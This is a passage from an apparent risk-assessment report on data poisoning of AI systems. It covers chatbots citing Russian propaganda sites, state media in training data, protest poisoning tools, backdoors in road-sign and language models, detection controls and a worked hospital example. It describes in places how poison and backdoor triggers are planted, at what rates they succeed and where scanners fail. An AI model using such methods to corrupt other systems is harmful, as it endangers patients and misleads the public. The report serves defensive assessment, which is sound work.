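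These audits tested real products and real planted pages, but the questions came from researchers rather than ordinary users. The false answers are demonstrated harm, while any effect on readers' beliefs is projected. Web traffic comes closest to measuring ordinary use. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian or pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025. Some visitors may have been checking a claim they doubted.

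### A second outlet and a leaked plan

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a similar audit of a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late head of the Wagner mercenary company founded this fake human rights group, which is under US and EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers put 50 of the group's claims, in three languages, to models from five companies. About 16.6 percent of the answers endorsed the material or treated it as part of a legitimate debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected the claims.

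OpenAI objected that the test used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral objected that its raw model lacks the checks built into its finished product. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* adds that the questions were leading and that the audit did not prove anyone had set up the websites to target AI models. Demos identified the source convincingly, but its case for deliberate poisoning is weaker because propaganda written for people can also reach a chatbot.

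A leak from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, provides better evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes 73 leaked documents that Bloomberg reviewed in June 2026. They set out a programme called "Project 2026" to build imitation reference sites, media outlets and think tanks. According to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, the plan for Germany alone called for about 200,000 web pages, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Bloomberg found three imitation encyclopedias, which their hosting company later blocked. The leak contains no evidence that any chatbot's answers changed.

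### Whether models have absorbed propaganda in training

A citation shows that a chatbot retrieved a page. None of the audits above showed that a model had absorbed the network's claims, which would require finding that it repeats them with web search switched off and then ruling out other sources.

Language models could plausibly absorb the Pravda network's claims in training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that links to the network on Wikipedia and X had multiplied since February 2022. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about four-fifths of them in Russian and Ukrainian. A developer who blocks the network's own sites would still collect Wikipedia articles that repeat their claims. The sites themselves are easy to block because their main addresses are public, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports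 that the developers of one open model blocked them.

The best evidence that political text changes models through training concerns official state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a large open collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase supplied the rest 3 to 10 percent of the time.

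The researchers then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80 percent of comparisons in Chinese. The Pravda network publishes more articles than that in a day, although in a model's training data they would be mixed with far more text from other sources.

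Messing, a co-author of the *Nature* study, later found that newer models complete such phrases more often. This may be because they were trained on more state media, or only because they memorise more of their training data in general. State media counts as data poisoning under this report's definition only if someone publishes it in order to corrupt a model. The *Nature* study does not claim to show that, so although it supports the mechanism, it is not a recorded attack.

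### The "real-world" cases in the INSS memorandum

Hershkovitz presents four cases as real-world: Tay, the Pravda network, attacks on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, and the corruption of warfarin doses. The last two were research. Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could use a well-timed edit to poison Wikipedia data or an expired domain to poison LAION. The warfarin attack, run on a research data set, changed the calculated doses of 75 percent of patients by an average of 93.49 percent, but no patient took those doses.

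The memorandum also overstates the Pravda case. It claims that the network "successfully poisons AI training data", but the evidence it gives is Wikipedia links and chatbot answers. It also says that none of the chatbots warned users about the network's content, but in the April 2025 audit, about 20 of the 34 answers with Pravda links cautioned that the claims were unverified or came from known disinformation. The memorandum's list consists of one recorded harm of uncertain mechanism, one campaign of disputed effect and two demonstrations, so an assessor who copied it as four successful attacks would be mistaken.

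### Poisoning as protest or self-defence

Some people poison data to protect their own work. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, alters a picture almost invisibly so that a model trained on it learns to confuse its subject with something else. Its developers say they want to make training on unlicensed images costly enough that companies pay for licences. The case for the tool is that it does no harm to companies that leave the pictures alone, and that artists have few other ways to refuse, since crawlers can ignore a website's request to stay away and lawsuits take years.

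The campaigns of 2026 go further. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to make future models useless by flooding the web with misleading material. One project, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to serve crawlers code with subtle errors. Supporters see this as resistance to companies that take creative work without permission, or to the building of ever larger models.

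This kind of protest is harder to confine to its target. False text on a public page can mislead human readers, and the person who posts it cannot choose who trains on it. TechRadar points out that large AI companies filter their data, while systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often depend on narrower data sets with fewer checks. A university group with a small open model could be harmed more than the company the protesters targeted.

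The evidence that tools such as Nightshade work comes from laboratories. Nightshade's developers reported in 2023 that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what an image generator drew for one chosen word. In 2025 another team reported that its tool, LightShed, recognised Nightshade images 99.98 percent of the time and could remove much of the alteration. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how artists' altered pictures have affected a commercial model.

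Large training sets dilute the faulty pages that campaigns plant to damage language models. If protesters got 100,000 faulty pages into a collection of 10 billion, the poison rate would be 0.001 percent, probably far too low to make a model useless. But Alber and colleagues' vaccine attack worked at the same rate, so a campaign that failed to damage the model as a whole could still harm people who ask about one narrow subject.

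### Software and computer security

Data poisoning can harm software through a model that writes code or a filter meant to keep attackers out. In 2021 Roei Schuster and colleagues poisoned a code-completion model so that it recommended weak encryption settings to programmers. In Hu and colleagues' work, agents wrote a command to download an attacker's program. These agents are a more direct threat because an agent can run its own commands. The researchers demonstrated both effects, but any resulting break-in is a projection.

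*WAPP* (2026) tests a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website. The firewall learned from live traffic what normal requests looked like and blocked everything else. After training on 990 genuine requests to a login form, it stopped all ten test attacks. It let through 17 percent of the attacks at a poison rate of 0.2 percent (about two poisoned requests), half at 0.5 percent (about five), and all of them at 1 percent (about ten).

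So few poisoned examples were enough, probably because the learner accepted any special character it had seen, even rarely. Extra clean traffic would dilute an average, but it would not remove a character from the learner's list of accepted ones. The poisoned filter also still accepted every genuine login in the test, so customer complaints would not have revealed the problem.

The experiment used test applications and was run on the assumption that the poisoned requests had already passed the firewall's older rules. The study's own defence, which admits a special character only if at least 90 percent of requests contain it, stopped every attack on the login form, even at a poison rate of 10 percent, but it also blocked 12 of 15 genuine logins. An assessor should ask how many attacks a defence stops and how many genuine logins it blocks, since an operator whose customers cannot log in will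 probably switch it off.

### Driving and defence analysis

The most commonly cited driving example comes from BadNets, which trained a model to read American road signs and planted a backdoor triggered by a small sticker. The model misread more than 90 percent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs changed little. After the model was retrained on Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percent on average.

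The misreading of the road sign has been demonstrated, but a crash is only a projection. A car might also have a map that marks the junction, a radar that detects crossing traffic and a driver who brakes. An assessor should check whether those safeguards work independently of the camera. Some reports of misread signs involve evasion rather than poisoning. In 2020, a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 after researchers put tape on it, but the researchers had not changed the training data.

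Public evidence on defence is almost entirely projection. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, relays a scenario in which an adversary alters how its vehicles look in training images so that target-identification software fails to recognise them. It also notes that the Pentagon already offers staff commercial language models. Poisoned public data used to train such a model could therefore affect military users without anyone breaching the Pentagon's own systems.

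Hershkovitz points out that intelligence analysts and models both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and other open sources. If one of these sources is corrupted, an analyst who checks the model's answer against it will find that the two agree, as could happen with the drug-advice model and its checker. Armed forces have good reason to keep any real incident secret, so the lack of public cases is especially weak evidence that none have occurred.

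### Public information

People who ask a chatbot about politics are most exposed where reliable text is scarce. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured state media in FineWeb, a family of open training collections. State media supplied only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. It supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages. More than half of those pages came from outlets under state editorial control, or about one in ten of all Uyghur pages.

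Blocking AI crawlers is a defence that can make this balance worse. In the English crawls, the controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to publishers blocking AI crawlers, because the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Publishers have legitimate reasons to opt out, but those who want models to train on their text have no reason to do so.

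They also tested retrieval with questions about territorial disputes. When a system retrieved one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. This demonstrates that one-sided sources can sway an answer even if nobody poisoned them. Effects on readers' opinions or votes are still only projected.

### Why incident counts mislead

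Counts of recorded attacks are too low because attacks of every kind, including medical ones, can look like ordinary errors and are hard to attribute. Companies may also choose not to disclose attacks they discover. Suppose 500 hospitals use an assistant for a year and none reports an attack. If every attack were reported, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the annual rate would be about 3 in 500, or 0.6 percent per hospital. If only one attack in ten were reported, the limit would be 6 percent, so the lack of reports would be much less reassuring.

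Counts are also too high because people use the label "poisoning" for laboratory demonstrations, evasion, and propaganda that a chatbot happened to find. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) discusses whether the alarm over grooming has become a moral panic. Repeated coverage adds to the total, since a single NewsGuard audit has led to dozens of news stories that a careless search could count as separate events.

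Databases can also exaggerate a case. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) says "Project 2026" created thousands of fake websites. Главком's account of the same leak describes a plan for 200,000 pages but reports that Bloomberg found three sites.

Before counting a case, an assessor should confirm that someone corrupted data on purpose, that a system learned from or stored that data, that an output changed, and that someone acted on that output. Cases that meet only the first condition still help estimate how often people attempt poisoning. Very few of the cases here clearly meet all four conditions, and the blocked printer software comes closest.

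For the language models now in use, deployment-time poisoning is better documented than training-time poisoning. Auditors have matched false answers to particular live web pages, and Microsoft has caught companies planting favourable prompts for assistants to remember. The White House and Avon hoaxes moved market prices, though no language model was involved. The recorded training-time cases come mostly from older filters that learned continuously, and none of the sources cited here traces a commercial chatbot's false answer to poisoned training data.

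Training-time poisoning is harder to trace, which probably explains part of that difference. An assessor can use recorded incidents to estimate how often people will try to poison a system's live sources, but for training data has to base the estimate mainly on who has access and what the attack would require.

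## Detecting poisoning and limiting the damage

No single control stops every kind of poisoning, so an assessor has to know what each one would miss. The table lists the main controls in the order an attack would meet them.

| Control | Stage it serves | Main cost | Effect on the exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and access limits | Both | Staff time, slower updates | May keep it from opening; speeds up the later search for bad items |
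| Data cleaning | Training-time | Expert checks, lost genuine cases | May keep it from opening |
| Targeted tests and backdoor scans | Mainly training-time | Writing tests, access to the model | Keeps it from opening if run before release; limits it to the gap between tests if repeated |
| Checks on retrieved sources | Deployment-time | Extra computing for each question | Can close it at the first affected question |
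| Screening of answers | Both | Reviewers' time | Can close it at the first wrong answer |
| Comparison of several models | Both | Running and maintaining extra models | Could cut months to days |
| Recovery plan | Both | Stored model versions and logs | Shortens the time between discovery and repair |

### Records and access limits

Provenance records show where each item of data came from, who changed it and when. Access limits reduce the number of people who can change the data. The clinic could use both measures for its patient records and guideline page, for instance by requiring a second person to approve every edit.

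Such records rarely show that a statement is false. A digital signature confirms only that a file has not changed since someone signed it, so a false record signed by an insider would still have a valid signature. The records help more once someone finds a problem. If the clinic traces one false record to an account that added 40 others, staff can check those 40 first instead of the whole archive. Abtahi and colleagues point out that medical archives often lack this information. They also warn against assuming that a model built in-house is safer, since insiders can reach its training data just as easily.

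In federated learning, nobody can inspect all the data, so the defence has to work on the updates that institutions send. Suppose five hospitals send values of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 19 for one parameter. The mean is 5, but the median is 2, so taking the median removes most of the outlier's influence. Abtahi and colleagues recommend such methods as the main defence for shared models, but call them inadequate against sophisticated attackers, who keep their updates within the normal range.

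### Cleaning suspect data

The filters that developers use to select good web text are poor at removing poison, because they score pages on how they read and not on whether they are correct. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested one such filter on text from Poison Fountain, the protest project that supplies faulty code. The filter passed 42.6 percent of that text, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages, so using it could nearly quadruple the poison's share of the text that remains.

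Searching for unusual examples also fails when the poison looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 genuine ones, then tried several anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The anomaly detectors flagged about 2 percent of all examples, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about two poisoned ones.

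Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, had more success with images by starting from a few confirmed cases of poison. Their main test used 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and 500 of the pictures were poisoned. The method needs 22 pictures that an expert has checked: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A program trained on a separate set of pictures converts every image into a list of numbers. The method then compares each unchecked picture with the 22, giving closer matches more weight, and deletes the picture if the poisoned examples account for at least half the total weight.

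In every test of attacks without a trigger, this method found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures. It deleted 1.5 to 2.0 percent of the data, and 35 to 51 percent of the deleted pictures were clean. Cleaning cut the success rate of one type of attack from 95–100 percent to zero, and of another from 75–100 percent to at most 5 percent. In one test, a rival method gave the same protection but discarded about 40 percent of the data. The program takes about 30 minutes to train and then four minutes to clean the set.

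Finding the two poisoned examples may cost far more than the computing. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86 percent of subtly altered pictures. At a poison rate of 1 percent, inspectors who caught 14 percent of the poisoned pictures would have to look at about 1,400 pictures to find two. The method therefore best suits an organisation that has already had an incident and kept the evidence.

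It was also weaker in other tests. With 200 classes of images, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack's successes fell from six in 20 trials to two, which could easily be chance. Four backdoor attacks still worked on 13 to 46 percent of test images, down from about 90 percent or more. Han and colleagues expect that the method may do worse on medical images and acknowledge that an attacker could try to evade it by making the poisoned examples less alike.

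### Poison and rare cases

A filter that removes unusual data also removes genuine records from unusual patients. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records labelled "ill", of which 980 show a high reading. Another 12 come from patients with a rare form of the illness that leaves the marker low, and the last eight are false records from an attacker who wants healthy people to have needless tests. Deleting every "ill" record with a low reading removes all eight false records and only 1.2 percent of the genuine ones, but it also removes every example of the rare form. A program trained on the rest will label patients with that form healthy. Overall accuracy will hardly change, because there are so few of these patients.

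The clinic would do better to use the filter to choose records for review. Checking 20 records against the original laboratory reports would take a morning and would prevent all 12 genuine ones from being discarded.

The same problem can arise when there is no poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) ran its filter on clean collections of captioned pictures. It removed 5 to 10 percent of the examples from single-source collections, but 20 percent from an equal mixture of three sources. One source lost 5 percent of its examples on its own and 41 percent in the mixture. A hospital that pools its records with those of a small clinic could therefore lose many of the clinic's patients. *GradSentry* (2026) explains that methods that cluster data may put genuine examples into a suspicious group even when none of the data is poisoned. An assessor should ask what a filter removes from clean data, broken down by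 source and type of patient.

### What accuracy tests miss

As with the poisoned medical models, an ordinary accuracy test can miss an error that affects only a small part of the subject being tested. MedQA, a common set of medical exam questions, has 1,273 questions in its English test. Suppose five concern warfarin, and poisoning makes a model get two of them wrong. Its score falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the random choice of questions can easily shift a score by a full point. A backdoor can leave the score unchanged, because none of the questions contains the trigger.

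A targeted test concentrates many questions on one narrow subject. If the poisoned model gets 40 percent of warfarin questions wrong, a set of 200 would produce about 80 errors. Choosing the subject is difficult because the assessor does not know which one the attacker chose. It makes sense to start with questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage, including borderline cases. Even 200 correct answers out of 200 show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate on similar questions is below about 1.5 percent. They give no assurance about other subjects or untested triggers.

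Targeted tests are also useful after release. If the clinic enters a test reading of 6 every morning, it will notice an altered guideline page or a badly retrained program within a day. That would cut the ten-day exposure window in the earlier example to one day at most, and the projected 1.44 serious injuries to about 0.14.

Some tools look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* lets a model generate text freely to see whether fragments of memorised poison appear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this tool found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

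The scanner may do worse when the trigger is not a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same kind of free generation on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

Many scans also need access to the model's internal workings. As *LoRAScan* (2026) notes, someone who uses a model through a supplier's online interface can only send prompts and read the replies. A hospital in that position would have to ask the supplier for its scan results and would still have to check its own documents and the assistant's memory.

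### Checking sources while the system is in use

An operator can screen a document collection before the assistant searches it. According to *CleanBase* (2026), wrongly deleting some genuine documents may matter little if others contain the same information. General medical facts often appear in several documents, but the clinic's own cut-off appears on only one page. A named member of staff should review any alarm about that page before the software deletes the page.

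Screening passages after the search has weaker support. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested several such filters, including one based on the source, and found little benefit. The test used one small model, and the differences look like noise, because at the lowest level of poisoning even a filter given the list of poisoned documents did worse than no filter. The paper also found that in a collection where 60 percent of the documents were of high quality, only 6 percent of the retrieved ones were, because the simple, confident wording of the lower-quality documents matched the questions more closely. Adding good documents therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use them.

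The tracing tool by Chen and colleagues measures which words in each retrieved passage most influence the model's answer. If the same influential words appear in several passages, the tool raises an alarm before the model replies. Those words often reveal the planted answer, so staff know what to search for. The tool takes about one to nine seconds per question.

The tool's best detection and false-alarm rates come from different settings. One setting detects over 90 percent of attacks on nearly all the models tested, and another keeps false alarms below 10 percent. A balanced setting detects about 88 percent of attacks, with false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions. When honest documents agreed on the answer, false alarms rose to 39 percent in a test of only 17 questions. Chen and colleagues tested the tool only on attacks with five planted documents per question.

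An older tool, RAGForensics, starts from an answer that someone already doubts and traces it back to the documents behind it. It identified 85 to 99 percent of attacks in Chen and colleagues' tests. This approach suits an investigation, but users remain exposed at least until someone becomes suspicious.

A system can decide for each question whether to rely on the retrieved documents, instead of judging the documents alone. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) built a program that collects five candidate answers, some using the retrieved passage and some not. It keeps the model's own answer unless it estimates that another is more likely to be right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

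| Method | Questions with poisoned passages | Research questions with genuine passages | Average of seven tests | Worst of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the passage | 86.4 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 48.1 |
| Always use it | 54.7 | 69.7 | 56.4 | 21.7 |
| Decide each time | 88.1 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.2 |

Switching retrieval off would therefore stop the poison but lose much of the benefit of retrieval. Deciding each time takes about 5.8 model calls per question instead of one. In the poisoned tests, the program still replaced 4 to 13 percent of the model's correct answers with wrong ones. It also relies on a second model to judge the passages, which might not recognise a new kind of attack. The main tests all used multiple-choice questions and artificial poison, so the results are not evidence of safety in a clinic.

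### Screening answers for false medical claims

Alber and colleagues propose a filter that checks the finished answer, so it can catch errors from either stage. GPT-4 breaks the answer into simple statements, each linking two medical terms, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. The filter looks up each statement in a knowledge graph of 416,302 such links that software extracted from medical papers. It flags answers whose statements the graph does not support.

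The filter caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages, a figure known as recall. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3 percent. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857, or 85.7 percent

F1 excludes the harmless passages that a filter correctly leaves alone, so it can be high when most of the passages in a test are harmful. The figures, together with the filter's overall accuracy of 78.1 percent, imply that about 71 percent of the passages in this test were harmful and that the filter flagged about 56 percent of the harmless ones.

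Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which ten are harmful. At the same rates, the filter catches nine of the ten but also flags about 5,600 harmless answers. Only about one alarm in 600 is real, and F1 falls to 0.3 percent. If a pharmacist spends a minute on each alarm, the review takes 94 hours, and the pharmacist will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about one alarm in 12 would be real, which staff could manage. The false-alarm rate might be different in a hospital, so an assessor should ask for it before relying on the filter.

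Most of the filter's errors seem to arise when GPT-4 turns prose into statements, or when the graph lacks a true statement. When Alber and colleagues tested the filter on true statements taken directly from the graph and on scrambled false ones, its F1 score was 99.3 percent. The graph could also be poisoned. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues used false abstracts to investigate this risk.

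Fixed limits are an easier check. A dispensing system can reject any dose above a set maximum, whatever the model recommends. But limits catch only extreme values, so they would miss a cut-off of 6.9 instead of 5.5.

### Comparing several models

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and older versions of the current model on the same cases, and having staff review the disagreements. If one supplier's model disagrees with the rest, it may be poisoned. If all the current models agree but differ from the older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

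Some disagreement is normal, since even expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 percent of cases. The proposal is therefore to look for a change in the pattern of disagreement, especially within one group of patients. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day and its models normally disagree on 40. Poisoning then adds two wrong results a day that the other models get right, all in a group of 50 daily patients where two disagreements are normal. The rise would take about 90 days to stand out clearly from ordinary variation in the hospital's total, but only about five days within the group. A hospital that watches many groups will get more false alarms, so it would need a stricter threshold and a few more days to detect the rise.

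These figures are illustrative, and Abtahi and colleagues describe their own proposal as theoretical and unvalidated. They have not measured how much computation it needs, how often it raises false alarms or how much work it would create for clinicians. It would fail if all the models shared a poisoned source, which is possible even when they come from different suppliers.

### Does privacy law prevent detection?

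Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law delays detection, partly because a hospital may need evidence of an attack to justify comparing patients' records, but can only get that evidence by comparing them. They add that most hospitals avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. Laws against discrimination also make it risky to treat certain patients as suspicious.

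A hospital can still design an audit within the law, and Abtahi and colleagues make part of this argument themselves. US rules allow hospitals to use records for their own operations, and for research under conditions such as removing names or getting approval from a review board. EU law also has provisions that can cover security and public health.

Many checks do not need identifiable records. Twenty hospitals could each report how often a shared model disagreed with their doctors, by age group and month, without sending any patient files. They would need to be careful with small groups, since a count of one can identify somebody. These totals could reveal a faulty X-ray model, but not a few hundred fake patient records spread across a health system.

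### Stopping the fault and repairing the system

An organization can stop exposing people to a fault before anyone understands its cause. If the clinic stops using the program and has a nurse apply the printed cut-off, no more patients go home because of the fault. A recovery plan should therefore specify who may switch the system off and what staff will do without it.

An operator can clean up after deployment-time poisoning by removing the false document, rebuilding the search index and deleting any memory entries that came from the document. This may take minutes if the operator finds every copy, including paraphrased summaries. Blocking the source prevents the software from collecting the same text again.

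A poisoned model is harder to repair. Restoring an earlier version is usually fastest, but it works only if the operator kept one from before the attack and knows when the attack began. It also loses any improvements made since. Retraining on clean data keeps the improvements, but the operator has to find the poison first, and a large model can take weeks to train. A hospital that bought its model depends on the supplier for either repair.

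Further training of the poisoned model is cheaper but less dependable. It did not repair Alber and colleagues' poisoned model, and Abtahi and colleagues warn that attackers can design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one training method that removed backdoors more successfully without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but the paper offers no guarantee that the method removes every backdoor. An operator who tries further training should repeat the targeted tests before putting the model back into service.

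Repairing the system does not help people it has already misclassified. If the clinic's page was wrong for two days, about 400 patients came in during that time, and about 16 of them had readings between the true cut-off and the false one. With a log of readings and page versions, staff can call back those 16. Without it, they would have to contact all 400. If a poisoned program ran for 60 days, staff would have to call back about 480 patients with a log, or about 12,000 without one.

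If a program gives the same result every time, staff can rerun the old cases through a clean version and review every result that changes. Language models may word their answers differently on each run, so a simple comparison would flag too many answers. Searching the logs for answers that used the false document is easier, but this works only if the system recorded which passages it retrieved. Otherwise, someone has to read every answer on the subject from the whole period.

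## A worked assessment of a hospital drug-advice assistant

This example applies the assessment steps and the formula to a fictional hospital. All the harm is projected, and because all the inputs are illustrative, the results do not estimate the danger at any real hospital.

The hospital's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day from doctors and nurses. A supplier fine-tunes its language model on staff feedback, and the assistant searches a store of drug guidelines for each question. An attacker wants it to recommend too high a dose of one blood thinner, which could make patients bleed.

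The attacker could reach the model through the feedback. In the drug-advice scenario that Abtahi and colleagues constructed, an insider slips 100 to 200 false examples into the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt its model. The attacker could instead alter a page in the guideline store, which takes only the password of someone with editing rights. The assessor scores the two routes separately:

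| | Training route | Retrieval route |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the drug each day | 5 | 5 |
| Share of those answers corrupted | 60% | 80% |
| Share of wrong answers acted on | 10% | 10% |
| Exposure window | 270 days | 14 days |
| Wrong answers acted on per successful attack | 81 | 5.6 |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected wrong answers acted on per year | 0.081 | 0.28 |

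For the training route, 5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 270 = 81, and 0.1 percent of 81 is 0.081. The calculation counts wrong answers acted on, not injuries. If one in 50 of those answers seriously injured a patient, a successful attack would cause about 1.6 serious injuries through the model and 0.11 through the store. The same fraction applies to both routes, so omitting it does not change the ranking.

A successful attack on the model does about 14.5 times as much harm as one on the store, but an attack on the store is 50 times as likely to succeed, so the store carries more expected harm. The ranking would reverse if an attack on the store were less than about 14.5 times as likely to succeed.

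NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) advises organisations to consider both the impact of a single event and the cumulative impact over time. Its example grid would be little help here. If an assessor rated the training route very low in likelihood and very high in impact, and the retrieval route low in likelihood and high in impact, both risks would be "low" on the grid.

### How good are the inputs?

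The figure of 10 percent for wrong answers that staff act on has some support from a trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI system made 120 wrong predictions, and 12 cases met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice in 7 percent of all 560 AI-supported assessments. The formula needs the share of wrong answers that staff follow, which would be higher in that study because some of the advice was right.

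The radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions much more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, which was meant to establish the system's credibility. A targeted attack could have a similar effect, because the assistant would still answer the other 995 questions a day normally.

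The share may also differ between the two routes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing an assistant's answer and its sources. When physicians were right at first and the assistant was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the assistant, and in 2 of 25 cases if they saw no such support.

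These numbers are small, and nobody planted the errors. But a planted guideline supports the false dose, whereas a poisoned model may contradict the genuine guidelines it cites. If staff acted on 65 percent of wrong answers from the retrieval route and 8 percent from the training route, they would act on about 36 wrong answers after a successful retrieval attack and 65 after a successful training attack. The retrieval route would then be the greater risk only if a successful attack through it were more than about 1.8 times as likely as one through training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that overreliance on automated advice seems to vary by task, interface and accountability, so the hospital should measure its own rate and use a range until then.

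The 270-day window is the midpoint of Abtahi and colleagues' estimate of 6 to 12 months. It is plausible only if staff rarely report errors. If staff act on a tenth of the wrong answers, they disregard the other 2.7 a day, or 729 over the window. If they report one in 100 of those, the hospital gets about seven reports in nine months, which could pass for ordinary mistakes. If they report one in ten, it gets about 73, and a nine-month delay in detection is hard to believe.

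The 14-day window equals the median time that intruders went undetected in the break-ins the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to its report *M-Trends 2026*. Those were general intrusions, and poisoning might be harder to notice. The formula also needs the mean time, which can be much longer than the median. Five incidents lasting 3, 7, 14, 30 and 146 days have a median of 14 days but a mean of 40.

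The yearly chances have the least support because the FDA, as quoted by the software vendor Censinet, warns against estimating an incident's likelihood from past data. RegDesk, a consultancy, describes another FDA approach: a manufacturer that lacks data on probability assumes the worst case or sets the probability to 1. Doing that here would leave 81 for the training route against 5.6, so the training route would rank first.

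A hospital that still wants a probability can make it easier to check by splitting it into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates the number of attackers, how often they attack and how often they succeed, and has an expert review the values. The hospital could likewise split the 5 percent into a 20 percent chance that someone attempts an attack and a 25 percent chance that the attempt works, so that a reviewer could challenge either number.

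### Varying one input at a time

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are illustrative too.

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Training route, per year | Retrieval route, per year | Training route ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the drug each day | 5 | 2–20 | 0.032–0.32 | 0.11–1.1 | Never |
| Share acted on, same for both routes | 10% | 5–65% | 0.041–0.53 | 0.14–1.8 | Never |
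| Share corrupted, training | 60% | 10–90% | 0.014–0.12 | 0.28 | Never |
| Share corrupted, retrieval | 80% | 15–90% | 0.081 | 0.053–0.32 | Below 23% |
| Training window | 270 days | 30–730 days | 0.009–0.22 | 0.28 | Above 933 days |
| Retrieval window | 14 days | 1–90 days | 0.081 | 0.02–1.8 | Below about 4 days |
| Chance of success, training | 0.1% | 0.01–1% | 0.008–0.81 | 0.28 | Above 0.35% |
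| Chance of success, retrieval | 5% | 1–20% | 0.081 | 0.056–1.1 | Below 1.4% |

The ranking is most sensitive to the estimate with the weakest evidence, the training route's chance of success. If that chance were 0.35 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the training route would come first, and nobody could confidently tell those two figures apart. The training route would also come just ahead if only 22 percent of answers were corrupted through the store, the low end of what Zhang and colleagues found when they altered one web page.

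The share acted on and the retrieval window have the largest effects on the total for both routes. Over the ranges tried, the first moves the total from 0.18 to 2.3 and the second from 0.10 to 1.9. The hospital can measure the share acted on by reviewing a sample of answers and prescriptions, and it can shorten the window itself, so it should start with these two. (A wider range makes any input look more important, so a reviewer should question the ranges as well as the original values.)

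### When 50 hospitals share the model

Suppose that 50 such hospitals use the same model, but each keeps its own guideline store. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that an attacker who tampers with a shared model can plant a backdoor without touching any hospital's own systems. One successful attack would lead to 50 × 81 = 4,050 wrong answers acted on. If the annual chance of such an attack is 0.1 percent, the expected number is 4.05 a year, compared with 0.28 for a store, so the shared model now ranks as the greater risk.

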